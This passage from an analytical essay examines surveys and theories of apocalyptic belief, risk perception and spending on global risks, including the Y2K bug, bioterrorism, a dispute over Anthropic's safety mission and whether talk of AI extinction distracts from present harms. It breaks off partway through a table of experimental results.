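Together the five beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16% in how much risk they would tolerate. These are respectable figures for a survey of attitudes, but most of the differences between people had other causes.

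Participants who thought the end was close were more willing than others to support drastic measures, even after the researchers accounted for neuroticism and political conservatism. UC Irvine points out that this does not fit some researchers' earlier suggestion that people who expect the end soon care less about the future.

The survey cannot show that the beliefs caused the attitudes. Someone might read about nuclear weapons, become alarmed, and only then conclude that the end is near. The two sets of questions also overlap somewhat in what they measure. People who expect humans to destroy the world must already think that something humans do is extremely dangerous, so they are unlikely to rate global risks as mild.

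Support for these actions is also an odd measure of whether people respond constructively. Spending $3 trillion a year might reduce a risk, but it is hard to see how overthrowing the government would prevent a pandemic or the collapse of supply chains. Support for martial law could as easily reflect the impatience with democratic politics that Hughes warned about.

### Where Hughes's types fit

Hughes's account best fits the findings on divine causes. He thought premillennialists would see little point in trying to change events because they expect them to follow a supernatural timetable. The participants who attributed the end to God were less willing to support extreme measures, while those who felt some control over events were more willing. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* adds that religious and non-religious participants agreed that humans play an important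 part in humanity's fate.

But strong belief in a divine cause can evidently go together with a sense of personal influence, since Muslim participants had the highest average scores across the five beliefs. Evangelical Protestants also scored high on divine causes, and tended to see the end as a step towards something better. Research on end-times belief and climate change is similarly mixed, according to *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, which mentions young evangelicals for whom the apocalypse meant renewal more than destruction.

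Hughes's utopians feel no need for public action because they expect a happy ending anyway. In the survey, people who welcomed the end did tolerate more risk, but they also gave more support to extreme measures. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the researchers found this puzzling. Part of the explanation may be that the measures included completely overthrowing the government. Hughes calls people "millenarian" if they think they can bring about the good age by smashing the old order, which a revolution would do. Someone who welcomes the end might support a revolution for the upheaval itself, with little interest in preventing a disaster. The researchers found that neither religious fundamentalism nor conspiratorial thinking accounted for the result, but a person can want a revolution without being prone to either.

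Billet's explanation for the tolerance of risk, given in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), is that people who think they have a role in the apocalypse and expect a utopia afterwards can bear threats that distress others. If he is right, the belief comforts them, which may make them slow to examine it.

The survey can't test Hughes's idea of messianism because it had no question about whether participants put their faith in a leader, a company or a project. It measured how much influence they thought they themselves had over the end, and a person who feels powerless may still trust a saviour completely.

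### Looking after ourselves

Randle and Eckersley asked more directly about giving up in an older survey, *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (2015). In early 2013 they asked 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia how likely it was that "our existing way of life will end" within 100 years, and how likely that humans would be wiped out. Over half (54%) put the chance that their way of life would end at 50% or more, and 24% put the chance of extinction that high. More Americans than Britons rated extinction that likely (30% compared with 19%), and the youngest adults were twice as likely as the oldest to do so.

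These estimates are far above the median of 5% that Coleman and colleagues later found among Americans for extinction this century. The answer format may have contributed to the difference. Participants chose from eleven steps with labels such as "some possibility", and the lowest two stood for 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, so nobody could answer 1 in 1,000. Randle and Eckersley themselves doubt that the figures are considered assessments of risk, and think they probably express a general fear about the future.

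The participants then said whether they agreed with six statements, two for each of three responses. Randle and Eckersley use "nihilism" to mean losing faith in any social or moral order, "fundamentalism" to mean retreating to beliefs held with certainty, and "activism" to mean trying to change how people think and live. Agreement with the stronger statement in each pair was 48% for nihilism, 36% for fundamentalism and 78% for activism. The next table compares the percentages who agreed among people who thought each disaster had at least a 50% chance of happening and among people who thought it less likely.

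| Statement, in brief | End of way of life: below 50% | End of way of life: 50% or more | Extinction: below 50% | Extinction: 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The future is grim, so look after ourselves and those we love (nihilism) | 42 | 52 | 44 | 60 |
| Enjoy life now and don't worry about the world's future (nihilism) | 35 | 33 | 32 | 38 |
| A final conflict between good and evil has begun (fundamentalism) | 27 | 44 | 29 | 58 |
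| Return to traditional religious teachings (fundamentalism) | 31 | 39 | 31 | 47 |
| Transform our worldview and way of life (activism) | 77 | 79 | 78 | 77 |
| Hope rests with a global movement for a fairer world (activism) | 70 | 66 | 69 | 65 |

The fearful were more likely than everyone else to want to look after their own, but about as likely to want the world to change. Among those who put extinction at 50% or more, 60% agreed with the first statement, about looking after their own, and 77% with the fifth, about changing the world. These add up to 137%, so at least 37% must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, since a parent can stock the cellar and also vote for disarmament.

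The first statement is also a poor measure of despair because it combines a claim that the future looks grim with a conclusion drawn from it. People who expect disaster will naturally accept the claim, and some may have agreed with the whole statement mainly for that reason. The second statement is a clearer test because people can accept it without being gloomy. People who expected the end of their way of life were slightly less likely than others to say that they shouldn't worry about the future.

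The largest gap in the table is over whether a final conflict between good and evil is under way. People who thought extinction likely were twice as likely as the others to agree that it was. This is the division of the world into friends and enemies that Hughes associated with apocalyptic thinking. Again, the survey can't show what caused the gap. The belief in a final battle may have come first, since people who hold it on religious grounds would probably give a high chance of extinction.

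Agreement with the activist statements is weak evidence that people will act, since the statements don't mention anything they would have to give up. The survey therefore suggests only that expecting the end goes with somewhat more concern for one's own circle, much more talk of good and evil, and no clear loss of interest in improving the world.

### Whether warnings demoralise people

In an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker used the same survey to support a much stronger claim. He wrote that the greatest danger of apocalyptic talk is that reasonable people will conclude that humanity is doomed. They would then have no reason to give up fossil fuels or press governments to rethink their nuclear weapons. As evidence, he noted that a majority of those who expected their way of life to end had agreed with the statement about looking after ourselves.

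The majority was 52% of the fearful. Pinker left out that 42% of less fearful people also agreed, so fear could explain a difference of ten percentage points. He also left out that 79% of the fearful wanted to transform how people live. The survey did not find that most people who expect a collapse have stopped caring about the world, though a reader of the essay would suppose it had.

Pinker has a better argument about mood. He cites the journalist Gregg Easterbrook, who thinks Americans are less happy than their prosperity would suggest because they fear that civilisation may collapse and that nobody can prevent it. Randle and Eckersley found that people who thought extinction more likely reported more stress, but the correlation was only 0.15, so differences in one account for about 2% (0.15²) of the differences in the other. The correlation between stress and expecting our way of life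 to end was 0.05, which is close to zero. Even the small link with extinction need not be an effect of warnings, because stress may make people gloomy about the world.

Torres, in *A detailed critique of one section*, replied to Pinker almost line by line. Torres complains that the chapter attacks positions few people hold and quotes other scholars out of context. On morale, Torres objects that Easterbrook's claim has no data behind it, and that worry might just as well lead people to fly less, donate money or study the dangers. Fear for the future led Torres into the field. Scholars of existential risk have also thought about morale more than Pinker allows. Bostrom wrote in one of the founding papers that the point was to look soberly at what could go wrong to improve the chances of survival. Others have tried to encourage "existential hope" by describing how good the future could be.

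The personal example proves little, because people who gave up on the subject do not write books about it. But Torres is right that Pinker had shown no harmful effect, and *Enlightened concerns of tomorrow* makes a similar objection to Pinker's remarks about the "drumbeat of doom". Pinker's defenders have mostly answered other points. *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), published by Why Evolution Is True, argues that a related article by Torres contained no substantive criticism of the data on human progress. That may be true, but those data don't show whether warnings discourage people.

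One of Pinker's own examples is evidence against his view that predictions of doom encourage people to give up. Before the year 2000, many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and experts warned that they might fail when 1999 became 2000. Some predictions were apocalyptic, with planes falling from the sky and missiles launching themselves. People responded by spending about $100 billion on reprogramming. Pinker thinks most of that was wasted, because countries and small firms that had done little came through without trouble, while Torres cites a US Senate report which concluded that the work had averted a crisis. Whoever is right, people acted on the warnings, perhaps because everyone knew what had to be done and by when.

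The best evidence for Pinker comes from a survey several years after his book. In April 2024 Avery Goods, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, asked 2,053 Americans how bright or dark the country's future would be and whether people could overcome its problems. She combined five such questions into a scale of what she calls the apocalyptic mindset. The third of participants with the bleakest outlook were about 10% less motivated to vote in that year's presidential election than the rest. They were also less likely to attend rallies, give money to a campaign or talk to others about voting. The outlook predicted these activities about as strongly as income did, but in the opposite direction. Republicans and Democrats had similar scores, so the result probably doesn't just reflect resentment of the party in power.

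This result may differ from that of Billet and colleagues, who found more support for action among people expecting the end, because the two surveys measured different beliefs. Goods defines the apocalyptic mindset as the belief that the future is both bleak and uncontrollable, so a high score includes what Hughes would call fatalism. Billet and colleagues asked separately how close people thought the end was and how much control they felt, and those who felt some control supported more action. Together, the surveys suggest that hopelessness discourages people from acting and that a sense of danger alone does not. The evidence is tentative because Goods's scale combines bleakness and lack of control in one score, and her participants reported whether they intended to vote, not whether they did.

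In Billet's survey, participants who expected a human-made end were more willing to act. This gives little support to his remark that dread of a climate apocalypse weakens young people's motivation to do anything about the climate. The remark could still be true of young people who think it is too late. A fair test would give one group a warning with a practical remedy, a second group the same warning without the remedy, and a third group no warning, and then observe what they did over the following months.

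### Saying it and believing it

All these surveys assume that people who say the end is coming believe it. In *Dreaming of the End of the World*, the philosopher Neil Levy thinks that many do not. He cites an international Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one in seven people said that the end of the world was near and 8%, by his account, named December of that year, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar was due to finish. Few of them seem to have worried much about it, let alone taken out large loans in the belief that they would never have to repay them. Levy compares such people to viewers absorbed in a television series about ancient aliens, who may say that they believe it but are enjoying it as a story.

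Levy tests whether a belief is sincere by asking whether people care how good their evidence is and whether they make sacrifices that would make no sense if they were wrong. Thousands of people were associated with the Millerites, who expected Christ's return in the 1840s, yet he finds only a few reports, mostly anecdotal, of members abandoning their businesses. He thinks climate scientists who predict catastrophe pass both tests, because they hold their evidence to strict standards and some have decided not to have children.

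The second test needs care, because people who expect a disaster often have good reason to live normally. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% will still think they'll probably need a pension. The participants in Billet and colleagues' survey were 50 years old on average, so an end "within my lifetime" might be thirty years away, which leaves plenty of time to pay off a mortgage. People who think nothing they do will help may also reasonably go on living as they always have. A cheerful routine is strong evidence of disbelief only when someone claims to be certain and names a date in the near future.

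Levy thinks it is too soon to say whether the experts who predict an AI catastrophe are true believers responding to good evidence. Some have made real sacrifices. Jacob Coxon, for example, gave up a job at Anthropic shortly before its shares went on sale, which presumably cost him a lot of money. But a sacrifice shows only that a person is sincere, and the followers of failed prophets have sometimes been sincere too. Levy's first test is more useful because it focuses on the evidence.

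If Levy is right about most people, the surveys overstate how many would change their lives because of an apocalyptic belief. That would also explain why more than a quarter of voters call extinction by AI likely, but hardly any of them name AI as one of their main concerns.

### Violence

A very small number of people who fear a catastrophe have killed others. Hughes thought in 2008 that attacks were most likely where believers gave particular scientists or firms a special role in the coming disaster, because believers would then think they could prevent it by stopping them. One of his examples is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement whose leader foretold an apocalyptic war. Its members killed more than a dozen people in an attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The other is Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician known as the Unabomber, who killed three people and injured 23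 between 1978 and 1995 in a campaign against industrial technology.

The two cases differ more than their pairing suggests. Aum's members followed a self-declared saviour and belonged to an organisation with money and laboratories, which closely fits Hughes's account of messianism. Kaczynski acted alone and followed nobody. His main complaint was that technology was taking away human freedom, and he wanted industrial society to collapse, which makes him very different from people who want to prevent a collapse. Only Kaczynski chose victims for their connection with technology, so he better illustrates Hughes's worry about attacks on scientists, while Aum better illustrates millennialism.

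Believing that a technology threatens humanity isn't enough to explain violence. Bill Joy and Ted Kaczynski had similar fears but acted on them very differently. Kaczynski had gravely injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter, and Joy thought he might be a target himself. In an essay published in 2000, Joy called Kaczynski a criminal but admitted that he found some merit in a passage Kaczynski wrote about how people could become dependent on machines. Joy responded to the danger he saw by calling for inspections and a code of conduct.

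The United States has more than 170 million registered voters. If 27% of them think AI is likely to cause human extinction, as Jain reported, that is at least 46 million people, and even a hundred attackers would be only about one in 460,000 of them. Belief in a final conflict between good and evil is also common, held by 47% of Randle and Eckersley's American participants. Anyone who used either belief to identify dangerous people would be wrong almost every time. An early abstract by Billet and colleagues mentions the idea that beliefs about the end can lead to anything from passive comfort to revolutionary violence, but their questions about extreme action concerned what governments and societies should do, not whether participants would hurt anyone.

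Even rare attacks can do great harm, since one person is enough to kill a researcher. Besides the moral argument against such attacks, there is a practical one that even a person convinced of the danger ought to accept. Several companies in several countries are building similar systems, so if one lost its laboratory or its leader, the others would carry on. An attack would also make it easier to treat everyone who warns about the technology as a threat. Hughes's advice to campaign for rules that cover a whole field avoids both problems and gives nobody a reason to single out an individual.

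Governments that fear a catastrophe can do far more damage than any lone attacker. Pinker gives two examples. In the arms race of the 1960s, American fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union led to the building of more nuclear weapons. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly because they feared that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons. President George W. Bush had said that the United States could not wait for proof that might come as a mushroom cloud. Pinker concludes that raising fears about hypothetical disasters can itself endanger humanity.

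These cases show the harm a false alarm can do, but they are poor examples of apocalypticism because neither government expected the world to end. Both believed that a particular enemy had, or would soon have, particular weapons, and both were wrong about facts that better intelligence could have corrected. False alarms about AI could do similar harm. A government that believed a rival was about to build a superintelligence might consider an attack, and the more decisive it thought the machine would be, the more attractive an attack would seem. People who warn about AI therefore have a particular duty to be accurate about how close such a system is and who is building it.

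### The dispute over a special mission

Some people who fear AI have publicly quarrelled with a company that shares their fear. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. The statement calls on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

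Hughes's point that former allies can seem worse than open opponents partly fits the dispute. The statement's introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but says Anthropic is different because it presents itself as a safety company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company as losing allies who helped make it what it is.

But the signatories do not share a fear of doom. They include Nate Soares, who thinks that superintelligence would kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Pinker, who has compared the idea of annihilation by AI with the panic over the year 2000, signed, as did his critic Torres. They could all sign because the statement reports Anthropic's warning about self-improving AI without asserting that it is correct. People who doubt the warning can sign because the company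 looks hypocritical, and those who believe it can sign because the company looks reckless. Some signatories run AI companies of their own, which gives them a commercial interest but does not affect whether the charges are true.

In *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that the signatories disagreed about almost everything else but could all see the risk when a firm comes to believe that "its own dominance is the greater good". He does not use the word "messianic", but Hughes used it in 2012 about the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute was thus accused of believing in its own special mission, and Soares, now its president, has signed a similar complaint about another organisation.

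Anthropic says its concern for safety is the reason it should be building these systems. It has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front than to leave that position to others. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports a speech that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave when the shares began trading. He said there was "a gigantic difference" between how AI would go with little attention to safety and how it would go with an obsession with it, and that the company had had this obsession from the start. The company also says it makes decisions that maximise good outcomes for humanity in the long run, a phrase that Tangermann (2026) quotes with some scorn in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*.

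The argument about rivals could be right or wrong, and arithmetic shows what it depends on. Suppose one careful firm is competing with several less careful ones, and whoever builds superintelligence first determines how dangerous it is. Then

total risk = (chance the careful firm is first × risk if it is) + (chance a rival is first × risk if it is)

In an invented example, the careful firm has a one in three chance of finishing first. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if it does and 20% if a rival does, so the total risk is about 16.7%. The risk would be 20% if the careful firm stayed out, so in this example it does some good by taking part.

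But by taking part, the careful firm may also speed up the race and make everyone in it more careless. If its competition raised both risks by a quarter, to 12.5% and 25%, the total would be about 20.8%, and the firm would have done better to stay out. The break-even point is an increase of one fifth, since 16.7% × 1.2 is 20%. People who agree that AI is very dangerous can therefore reach opposite conclusions about Anthropic, depending on how much they think it speeds up its rivals, which nobody has measured. Anthropic is also badly placed to judge this fairly, because one answer allowed it to raise $81 billion from its share sale and the other would require it to close.

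This is why critics care so much about promises that outsiders can check. The Center for AI Safety complains that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development regardless of what its competitors did. Such a promise is hard to keep because pausing alone would give the lead to firms that Anthropic considers less careful. Without it, however, Anthropic could use the same argument about rivals to justify continuing at almost any level of danger, as long as another firm seemed worse.

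Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to restrain the company. It can override the company on safety and security, and can delay or stop the release of a model. Critics doubt that it will. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, whose chair signed the statement, points out that the trustees have no authority over daily decisions, and one former employee does not think the trust has any meaningful power. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, says that the trust and the founders together hold the power to govern the company, and that people outside it can either trust them to balance society's interests properly or not.

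## Which dangers get attention and money

Arguments over AI companies take up attention that people could give to other dangers. In 2008 Bostrom and Ćirković thought global warming received a disproportionate share of concern about global risks. At the time, infectious diseases caused about 15 million deaths a year, a quarter of the total, yet people did not always recognise how large a risk pandemics were. Expected harm alone doesn't explain which dangers people worry about, so researchers have looked for other causes.

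### Dread and unfamiliarity

In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The researchers also asked about nine characteristics of each risk, such as whether people took it voluntarily and whether scientists understood it. Two dimensions explained most of the variation in the answers. Slovic called the first "dread", which is high for dangers that seem uncontrollable, involuntary and able to kill many people at once. The second was "unknown risk", which is high for dangers that are new, invisible, slow to take effect or poorly understood. In later work he found that the more people dreaded something, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

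Deaths in a typical year had much less influence. The League's members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item on the list, while a group of experts ranked it 20th. The members thought it killed very few people in an average year, but they were afraid of what could happen in an exceptionally bad one.

Slovic did not regard this as simple ignorance. People may reasonably object more to a danger they never agreed to, or one that could harm future generations, than to one that kills the same number of people who chose to take the risk. A count of expected deaths leaves these differences out. So people who worry about a hazard more than its expected deaths would suggest may be making an error or applying a different standard.

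Newer studies support part of this scheme. Sokolowska and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, asked 382 people about 24 activities, nine of them related to newer concerns such as global warming and fake news. The average ratings again fell along the two dimensions, but individual participants' ratings fitted them only modestly. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, used a list of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI. Nine ratings like those of 1978 explained 81.8% of the differences in how risky people thought the items were. Most of the pattern came from one dimension resembling dread, and novelty was related to that dimension at least as much as to the second, so dread is the better established of the two.

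AI and pandemics probably both rank high on dread and unfamiliarity, the two main factors in Slovic's theory of risk perception. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability, though this is inferred from Slovic's theory, not measured. *Factors influencing risk perception during Public Health Emergencies of International Concern (PHEIC)* points out that a new virus is invisible, may be deadly and has no known cure at first, and that an official emergency declaration adds to the alarm.

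In April 2020, Ann Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues surveyed 3,203 American adults for *Credible Threat* (2020), asking some about the coronavirus and others about climate change. People found the coronavirus slightly more dreadful than climate change and thought scientists understood it less well. They thought neither threat was very controllable.

If unfamiliarity caused much of the fear of AI, that fear should fade as people use AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that Americans' views of AI scientists did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025, even though AI became more common in everyday life. However, one year is a short time, and the main complaint was that AI research has unintended consequences. Experience with AI could strengthen that complaint as easily as weaken it.

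Americans in one survey ranked extinction below homelessness, which Slovic's dimensions do not explain. Dread may affect how alarmed people are when asked about a danger without making that danger the problem they most want the government to solve.

### Vivid outcomes and spreading alarm

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues that people who vividly imagine a terrible outcome give too little attention to how likely it is. He calls this probability neglect. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people said how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. For a possible loss of $20, the median answers were $1 and $18, so probability made far more difference when only money was at stake.

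Probability neglect can lead to too much concern or too little. Someone who can picture a terrorist attack may fear a one-in-a-million chance of it as much as a one-in-a-thousand chance. If the same person can't picture a danger, they may treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of it as zero.

The economist Timur Kuran and Sunstein described in 1999 how such reactions spread through a society. In what they call an "availability cascade", talk about a danger makes it easier to bring to mind and so seem more plausible, which leads more people to talk about it. Some join in because they take other people's concern as evidence, while others have doubts but keep quiet to protect their reputations. "Availability entrepreneurs", such as campaigners, start or strengthen a cascade on purpose.

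Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a buried chemical dump. Residents campaigned in the late 1970s, reporters covered them heavily, and in 1980 Congress passed a national law on cleaning up toxic waste. Kuran and Sunstein thought that the evidence that the chemicals had made residents ill was weak, and that doubters had been afraid of seeming callous.

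A cascade can mislead even people who reason well. Suppose several people start out undecided about a danger, and each has a private clue that is twice as likely to be right as wrong. The first two have clues that point to danger, and say so. The third has a clue that points to safety, but the three clues together still make danger twice as likely as safety (2 × 2 ÷ 2), so the third person agrees with the first two. Everyone afterwards is in the same position, so a hundred people may end up warning of the danger based on only two clues.

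The alarm about AI in September 2026 may have been partly a cascade. Within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, colleagues backed him and the heads of three AI companies called for a slowdown. Their agreement is good evidence of danger if they judged it independently, but much weaker evidence if they were following one another. Pressure to conform can also hide a danger if researchers keep their worries to themselves for fear of ridicule.

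### Fears and ways of life

Psychological explanations of this kind apply to everybody, so they don't explain why groups within one country fear different things. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1982 that people pay most attention to dangers that fit their view of how society should work. Egalitarians, who distrust powerful companies, readily believe that industry is poisoning the environment. Individualists, who value free markets, suspect that such claims are an excuse for regulation. People who value hierarchy worry more about crime and disorder. Karl Dake developed questionnaires to measure these outlooks, and the legal scholar Dan Kahan later tested the idea in experiments.

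Kahan and colleagues studied views of nanotechnology, which most Americans then knew little about. People who received no information had similar views of it whatever their cultural outlook. Those who read the same balanced account of its risks and benefits divided along cultural lines, so more information does not always bring people's views closer together.

The theory is less successful at predicting what an individual will fear. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, found that Dake's scales accounted for roughly a tenth or less of the differences in perceived risk.

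So far AI has not divided Americans as climate change has. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that AI was not a polarised issue, though trust in scientists to consider the public's interests differed by party. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* likewise finds that opinions of AI research are less politicised but more negative than opinions of climate research. Party is only a rough guide to the outlooks that Douglas and Wildavsky described, but these results suggest that most Americans' concern about AI is not yet a sign of political loyalty. The nanotechnology experiment suggests that this could change as people learn more.

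### What a budget implies

Spending is another measure of how seriously a society takes a danger. Posner suggests working backwards from a budget to the probability that would justify it:

implied yearly probability = yearly spending ÷ loss if the disaster happens

If a government spends $1 million a year on a disaster that would cost $1 billion, its spending implies a 1 in 1,000 chance of the disaster each year. If scientists think the chance is 1 in 50, the government may be spending too little.

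Posner's method requires a price for lives. Economists infer one from what people pay to avoid small risks. They say that someone who would pay $70 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death values a life at $7 million ($70 ÷ 0.00001). Posner uses this figure for Americans, but puts the cost of human extinction at only $600 trillion, or about $90,000 for each person alive in 2008. He calls this estimate extremely conservative. Valuing each life at $7 million would make the loss nearly eighty times as large, so the probability implied by any given budget for preventing extinction would fall to about one-eightieth of its value.

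Asteroids are a good test of whether spending matches risk because scientists know the odds. NASA spent $4 million a year mapping the dangerous ones. Dividing that by $600 trillion, the assumed cost of human extinction, implies a chance of extinction of 1 in 150 million a year. Posner puts the chance that an asteroid ten kilometres across will hit the Earth at 1 in 75 million a year, so on this measure the budget was about half what it should have been. The comparison favours NASA because it leaves out smaller asteroids, which strike more often and which the same money also helped to find.

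Bostrom and Ćirković warn that the implied probability is only a first attempt at judging whether a budget is large enough. If $1 million pays for every useful precaution, there is no reason to spend more, however likely the disaster is. Spending should depend on the marginal return, which is how much the next dollar would reduce the risk. Posner makes the same point. Suppose a $100 billion disaster has a 10% chance of happening, for an expected loss of $10 billion, and the government cuts that loss to $500 million by spending $1 billion. The implied probability is $1 billion divided by $100 billion, or 1%. This is a tenth of the true probability, so the budget looks far too small. But spending another $1 billion to remove the remaining $500 million of expected loss would be a waste.

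The calculation can also depend heavily on guesses. Posner applies ordinary cost–benefit analysis to the collider at Brookhaven, which cost $600 million to build and $130 million a year to run. He guesses that its experiments are worth $250 million a year and that it has a 1 in 10 million chance each year of destroying the Earth, which adds an expected loss of $60 million a year. Over ten years, the costs total $2.5 billion (600 + 1,300 + 600, in millions), equal to the benefits. Posner concludes that the costs are greater, which is true only if later benefits count for less than money spent at the start. He also mentions a published estimate that puts the danger about fifty times lower, which would make the collider clearly worthwhile.

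### Bioterrorism and natural epidemics

Hughes thinks apocalyptic fear drew American money away from natural diseases. The Clinton administration began large programmes against bioterrorism in the 1990s, although public health advocates such as the journalist Laurie Garrett said the money would do far more good if spent on detecting and fighting new infections around the world. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration concentrated even more on bioterrorism. Hughes considers a bioterrorist attack less likely and less deadly than pandemic influenza. He blames this emphasis on bioterrorism on the millennial expectations of the religious right and neoconservatives, and on lobbying by biotechnology companies.

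By Posner's figures, the federal government was spending about $2 billion a year to prevent a bioterrorist attack, and $2.5 billion in 2005. He put the cost of an attack that killed 100 million Americans at $700 trillion, which he rounded up to $1 quadrillion to allow for the collapse that would follow. Spending $2 billion a year to prevent such a loss implies a yearly probability of 1 in 500,000, which seemed low to him. He still did not conclude that the government should spend more, because there might be no further precautions that worked, and hiring more people for biological defence would also increase the number able to mount an attack. Posner and Hughes had different attacks in mind. If a typical attack would kill a few dozen people, $2 billion a year looks extravagant.

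Fear of the apocalypse may not have been the main cause. In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators, and five people died. Officials had a recent attack to respond to, whatever they believed about the end of the world. The government did not ignore influenza either. In November 2005 President Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic, and Congress approved most of it.

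COVID-19 severely tested Hughes's argument. The disease killed more than a million Americans, and the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021. Scientists still dispute whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory accident, but US intelligence agencies concluded that nobody had developed it as a weapon. Garrett's warning was well founded even before COVID-19, because influenza had caused three pandemics in the twentieth century.

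US spending on emergency supplies also supports Hughes. The New York Times reported in 2021 that, for much of the previous decade, nearly half of the national emergency stockpile's yearly budget had gone to anthrax vaccines. Officials had not replaced most of the protective masks they handed out during the 2009 flu pandemic, and hospitals ran short of masks in 2020.

But some of the money spent out of fear of an attack helped against COVID-19. The Pentagon's research agency gave Moderna up to $25 million in 2013 to develop its RNA technology as a defence against infectious diseases and biological weapons, and Moderna later used that technology in its COVID-19 vaccine. An agency that Congress set up in 2006 to develop drugs and vaccines for both attacks and pandemics helped finance several COVID-19 vaccines. Posner had recommended vaccines that work against many diseases, which would be useful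 whatever caused an outbreak. The fear of bioterrorism seems to have done less harm when officials paid for research with wider uses than when they bought protection against a single weapon.

More money for epidemic preparation might not have been enough. In October 2019, an international index ranked the United States first for epidemic readiness, but the United States went on to have one of the highest COVID-19 death rates of any rich country.

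### The year 2000

Hughes gives the Y2K computer bug as an example of apocalyptic fear put to good use. He writes that hundreds of thousands of engineers learned to repair old software, and that the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, new equipment and emergency plans. Some Christians saw the bug as a sign of the end times, and some secular people stored food and guns. He thinks this anxiety helped push governments and companies to act, though he accepts that they may have spent the wrong amount.

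A quiet New Year's Day cannot show whether the repairs were necessary. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that the bug would cause widespread failures if nobody fixed it, and a 95% chance that repairs would work. Nothing much goes wrong if the danger was imaginary, and nothing much goes wrong 95% of the time if it was real. After the quiet day, the probability that the danger was real is

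(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) = 48.7%

When precautions prevent a disaster, the public sees an expensive warning and no disaster, just as it would after a false alarm. An observer learns almost nothing about whether the warning was right, and better precautions make it harder to distinguish a prevented disaster from a false alarm.

Places that took few precautions, such as Italy and Russia, are more informative. Pinker points out that they came through without trouble, which is evidence that some of the spending was unnecessary. This evidence is weaker than it looks because countries that did little often relied less on old computers and could use software that American companies had already corrected. They could also wait for something to fail and then repair it, which was reasonable for a payroll system but not for an air traffic control centre.

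The year 2000 computer fault was real. In northern England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the date changed, and about 150 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. This seriously harmed those families, but it was far from the collapse of civilisation. The first repairs, to banks and power stations, were probably well worth their cost, but the last ones, to systems whose failure would have been a nuisance, probably were not. Fear of collapse may have led people to pay for both kinds of repair.

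Hughes may also overstate the role of anxiety. A company whose computers failed would lose its own money, so it had a commercial reason to repair them and could not leave the job to others. Most global risks do not create the same incentive to act.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of AI companies think attention is going to the wrong danger. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk called for slower development of AI because of the risk to humanity. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She added that the people who profit from AI are likely to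 profit from investment in AI safety too. Her argument does not depend on whether the executives are sincere. Philip Ball made a similar complaint the same month.

One version of this charge is that members of the public who hear that AI may kill everyone will care less about biased software, false information or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

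Each participant in the treatment groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about threats to human existence, another about present harms and a third about benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items, all in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened.

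The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about extinction differed from those of the control group.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
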